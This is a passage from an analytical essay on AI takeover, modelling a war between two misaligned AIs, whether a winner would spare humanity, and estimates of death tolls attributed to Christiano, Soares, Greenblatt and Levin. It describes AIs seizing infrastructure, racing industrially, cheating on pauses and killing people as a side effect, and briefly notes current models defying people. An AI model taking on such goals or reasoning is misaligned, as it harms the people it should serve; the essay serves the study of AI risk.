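Hacking alone can kill people. If the AIs fought for control of the software that runs power grids, water supplies and hospitals, those services could fail. An AI that only wanted to take them over would try to keep them working, but one that was about to lose them might prefer to shut them down.

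Even if one AI won without killing anyone, it would then be free to expand. Without a rival, it could build more slowly or start in space, but nine doublings of energy use on the ground would still warm the Earth by 6°C.

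## Would the belligerents spare the Earth?

Christiano pointed out in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that had already won could leave people alive and the Earth livable at almost no loss to itself. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main loss from sparing people is time, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. On Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies become unreachable, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe.

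An AI that cared even slightly about people would accept that loss, and Christiano thinks slight concern is quite likely. People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income (about $100 a year) on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences will probably be as messy as people's, and it will have interacted a lot with the civilisation that made it.

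### Restraint against a rival

Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that slowed down to spare humanity could lose everything to a rival, whereas without a rival it would lose almost nothing.

Suppose two evenly matched AIs double their capability every week, and one of them stops growing for a month so that people can survive. Its rival keeps growing and ends the month about 20 times as capable (2^(30/7)). The table uses the simplest version of the odds given earlier for a three-week lead.

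| Length of the pause | Part of the universe an AI without a rival loses | Rival's capability relative to the AI that paused | Chance of winning after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 1.1 times | 48% |
| One week | 1 in 260 billion | 2 times | 33% |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 20 times | 5% |

Pausing for a month lowers the AI's chance of winning by 45 percentage points, an expected loss 27 billion times as large as an unrivalled AI would suffer from the same pause. To accept this, the AI would have to value humanity's survival almost half as much as the whole universe. Even then, the pause might achieve nothing, because the rival could ruin the Earth by itself.

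The result doesn't depend on very fast progress. If capability doubled every four months, a month's pause would lower the chance of winning from 50% to 46%. That loss is still more than two billion times the loss to an AI without a rival. A large lead doesn't remove the problem either. In the version of the odds where capability matters more (m = 3), an AI 1,000 times as capable as its rival would raise its risk of defeat from one in a billion to about seven in a million by pausing for a month. That risk is tiny, but slight concern for people wouldn't justify taking it.

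Some ways of sparing people would lower an AI's chance of winning much less than a pause would. Suppose its industry has grown to 10,000 terawatts, and it gives people in shelters 20 terawatts, as much as all of humanity uses now. That is 0.2% of its power. If strength is proportional to energy, its chance of winning against an equal falls from 50% to 49.95%. An AI would do this if it valued people's survival at more than a two-thousandth of the universe, which is still about 500,000 times as much concern as one part in a billion. The shelters would also have to be ready before the growing industry made the outside unlivable.

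### A loss that neither side counts

Fearon's model leaves out harm to third parties. If a war also killed every human, neither side's cost of fighting would change, so the bargaining range would not widen. Economists call such a loss an externality, as when a factory's smoke harms neighbours who have no say in how much it produces.

If the AIs cared about people, they would count some of the harm to humanity as their own loss. Suppose each valued humanity's survival as much as a billionth of the universe and expected a war to kill everyone. Each would then lose an extra billionth by fighting, which would widen the bargaining range by two parts in a billion. Without that concern, two patient AIs whose war would delay the winner by ten years would have a range of the same width, so this slight concern would double it. Even then, the range would be so narrow that a little uncertainty about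 the rival's strength could lead to war.

A very slight concern for people would hardly affect how the AIs fought. An AI that valued people at a billionth of the universe would ruin the Earth for any advantage that raised its chance of winning by more than a billionth.

### Would an AI without a rival care at all?

Soares thinks a rival makes little difference to whether people survive. His *But why would the AI kill us?* explains why an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them, and none of his reasons requires a war. Some object that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. An AI able to rearrange matter well enough could turn people into something more useful to it than a trading partner.

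He accepts that an indifferent AI is an assumption, and defends it by arguing that making an extremely capable AI care even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who protected nature might redesign it to suit their tastes, and he doesn't count that as sparing anyone.

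Christiano replies that Soares is far too confident about the psychology of advanced AI. He could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care a bit, but not one as low as 10%. The disagreement matters more for a lone AI than for two at war. If Soares is right, people die either way, only sooner if there is a war. If Christiano is right, a war could kill people whom either AI alone would have spared.

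A further objection is that an AI could like people slightly without being willing to give up resources for them. The galaxies lost in a month add up to about a quarter of one galaxy, or at least ten billion stars. An AI that valued every star might prefer those stars to people, even if it would keep people when doing so required no sacrifice. Defenders of the argument reply that few people would kill the inhabitants of another planet to gain one more galaxy, however many stars it had. This seems true of people, though even those with this attitude have often killed to avoid losing a war. It is much less certain that a misaligned AI would share the attitude.

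### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on these possibilities in 2025, in Redwood Research's notes on fatalities. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, and he estimates that about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He considers three causes of death:

- Killing people could help the AIs take power or keep it. If people haven't already died out because of industrial growth, he expects this to kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
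- Industrial growth could kill people as a side effect. He puts the chance that a large share of humanity dies this way at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction.
- The AIs could want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because people featured so heavily in their training. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Greenblatt derives his estimate for industrial growth most explicitly. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight wish to keep people alive, either because they care themselves or because others, such as aliens, might offer them something in return. He puts the chance that a slight wish isn't enough at 20%, because the AIs are impatient, act irrationally or are racing each other. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial growth. He raises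 this to 75%, mainly because he sees a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to use over a thousandth of their resources on people.

A long industrial race between two AIs would make one of his exceptions certain. If slight concern were never enough, only the 30% chance of strong concern would protect people, and the risk of mass death from industrial growth would rise from 25% to about 70%. Even that estimate may be too hopeful when capability doubles weekly, because pausing for a single day lowers the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, 25 times as much as a thousandth. The prospect of payments from aliens would protect people especially weakly during a war, because an AI could collect them only if it won.

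Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that the AIs would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. The structure of his estimate is more useful than the total because it shows which numbers a war would change.

### Levin's two outcomes

John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, expects either few deaths or extinction. He puts the chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1% of people at 63%. He gives 29% to extinction, or to a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, and only 8% to anything in between. He has four reasons:

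- People would resist if they saw the oceans about to boil. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.
- Defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until there are too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses.
- Killing about half of humanity is a narrow target. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. A superintelligence able to kill billions could soon have the power to kill them many times over.
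- The AI might be irrational. Today's models usually defy people when they are confused or have slipped into a malicious persona, so a future AI might kill people even at great cost and risk to itself.

Levin calculates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. This matches his other figures if takeover means only the 29% and 8% outcomes and half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. His estimate may therefore differ from Greenblatt's partly because Greenblatt's 50% includes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, while Levin seems not to count those outcomes as takeovers.

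His argument fits a war between AIs less well than a war between an AI and humanity. The AIs could stop fighting for reasons unrelated to people, such as one side running out of chips, and the human death toll would stop at whatever level it had reached. Published estimates of deaths in a nuclear war, which run up to five billion, fall in the middle range he considers unlikely. But his point about collapsing defences fully applies, because survivors would have no hospitals, power grids or armies left if the winner turned on them.

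| Author | What the author expects after a takeover | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Everyone dies if the AI is indifferent | The usefulness of people's energy and materials, and the difficulty of making an AI care |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths | The low price of sparing people, and guesses about AI preferences |
| Greenblatt | 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction | Separate guesses for three causes of death |
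| Levin | 89% of people die on average | Analogies with pandemics, genocides and plane crashes |

None of the four estimates is based on observations of AIs that had power over people. Christiano and Soares both said they hadn't thought about the question much, since each cares more about other consequences of a takeover. Christiano's claim about war is better supported than his 50% estimate, because it assumes only that growth decides who wins and that sparing people slows growth.

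### Agreeing to fight without ruining the Earth

Two AIs that went to war might still agree on limits. If both stopped growing for the same month, the odds would stay even and each would lose only one part in 60 billion of the universe.

Goldstein discusses limits of this kind in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, though for wars between people and AIs. In his example, each side chooses a limited or a total war:

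| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a limited war** | 0.4 each | A 0, B 0.3 |
| **A fights a total war** | A 0.3, B 0 | 0.1 each |

Each side does best to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein expects landmarks such as Schelling's coastlines to help each side predict what the other will do. These are focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. People trying to guess the same positive number without talking, for example, tend to pick 1. In war, the distinction between nuclear and other weapons stands out in the same way, and in the Korean War China and the United States limited their fighting to a third country.

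Goldstein worries that in a war between people and AIs, the AIs may have no cities, territory or civilians of their own. Two AIs are more alike, because each has data centres, chips and copies, so each can answer an attack in kind. They could also talk to each other, and if both had learned from human writing, they would know the same precedents.

But their similarity would not protect people. In 1962 the American defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed aiming at the enemy's forces instead of its civilians, to give the enemy a reason to spare American cities. That works because each side has civilians it wants to protect. Two AIs would each want to protect their chips, and neither would gain by offering to spare people. A rule against bombing data centres might benefit people living nearby, but only by accident.

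Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for acts of war. In Goldstein's version, each human city corresponds to one of the AIs' computing clusters. Under a similar list between two AIs, A would destroy one of B's clusters if B ruined a city. But A would destroy that cluster anyway if doing so helped it win. The list deters B only if A would otherwise have left the cluster alone and is committed to attacking it in retaliation, even though A barely minds harm to people.

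Industrial growth is harder to limit than weapons because a side can gain by cheating. In Goldstein's table, a side that breaks the limit on weapons gets 0.3 instead of 0.4, but in a joint pause on growth, an AI that secretly kept growing would do much better than one that kept its word. Its advantage would depend on how soon the other AI noticed and started growing again. If industry doubled every week, the cheater's chance of winning would rise to 52% after a day, 67% after a week and 95% after a month.

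If the only penalty for cheating were the end of the pause, an AI that valued people at a billionth of the universe would cheat unless its rival could catch it within about four thousandths of a second. A focal point would not solve this problem. The AIs would need an enforceable treaty with a larger penalty, and two AIs that could enforce such a treaty could probably have settled the war itself.

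Limits should therefore hold best where breaking them brings no advantage. For example, once neither AI depended on people, neither would gain by spreading disease, so both could give up biological weapons without losing anything. Limiting growth would do more for the biosphere, but the AIs would have to give up what wins the war.

Monitoring would be fairly easy once the industry was large, because an AI can't easily hide the waste heat from a thousand terawatts. It could hide a much smaller expansion, though, and early in a war that might be enough to win. Any cap in terawatts would also be arbitrary. If the AIs agreed to expand only in space, the edge of the atmosphere would be a much clearer, natural boundary. But they would first have to build the necessary factories and rockets on Earth, and that is when each would be most afraid of falling behind.

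Even a sincere agreement could break down by accident. Goldstein notes that AIs may decide extremely fast, and that mistakes become more common as decisions speed up. An AI that saw its rival break the agreement would have little time to find out whether the breach was deliberate.

### War, merger and an uneasy peace, from the human side

If the two AIs merged, their successor would have no rival to race, so the month's delay from sparing people would again lose it about one part in 60 billion. If one of the AIs valued people at a billionth of the universe and its goal had half the weight in the merger, the successor would value them at half a billionth, 30 times the loss from the delay. The other AI would have little reason to object to such a small concession.

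A merger also makes it more likely that at least one party cares about people. If each of two AIs has an 85% chance of having some concern for them, as Greenblatt estimates, and their preferences are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one does. Their preferences probably wouldn't be independent, since developers train their models in similar ways, so the true figure may be closer to 85%. A merger likewise makes it more likely that at least one AI wants to harm people and brings that wish into the merged preferences.

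By Greenblatt's numbers, the risk of mass death from industrial growth is at most about 25% without a race and about 70% in a long race. People would still have no say in the merger, and if neither AI cares about them, the merger would kill them as surely as a war would, as happens in the first ending of *AI 2027*.

A short war need not be much worse for people than a merger, because it would end before industry could overheat the planet. As after a merger, the winner would have no rival, so even slight concern for people would be enough to save those who survived the weapons. People would therefore have reason to hope for a quick end to the war, whichever side won, unless they knew that only one of the AIs cared about them.

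The best case for people may be a lasting rivalry without a war. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. If there are several such AIs and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much from people loses them, so it takes less and avoids a catastrophe. In the model's bleakest version, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity.

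Two AIs a few weeks old may well be close to that version. An AI that expects the contest to be over in a month gains little from people's future work and may prefer to take everything at once. The freedom to move, which protects people from theft in peacetime, could also make them less safe in a war, because an AI that couldn't keep its workers might kill or trap them to stop them from helping its rival.
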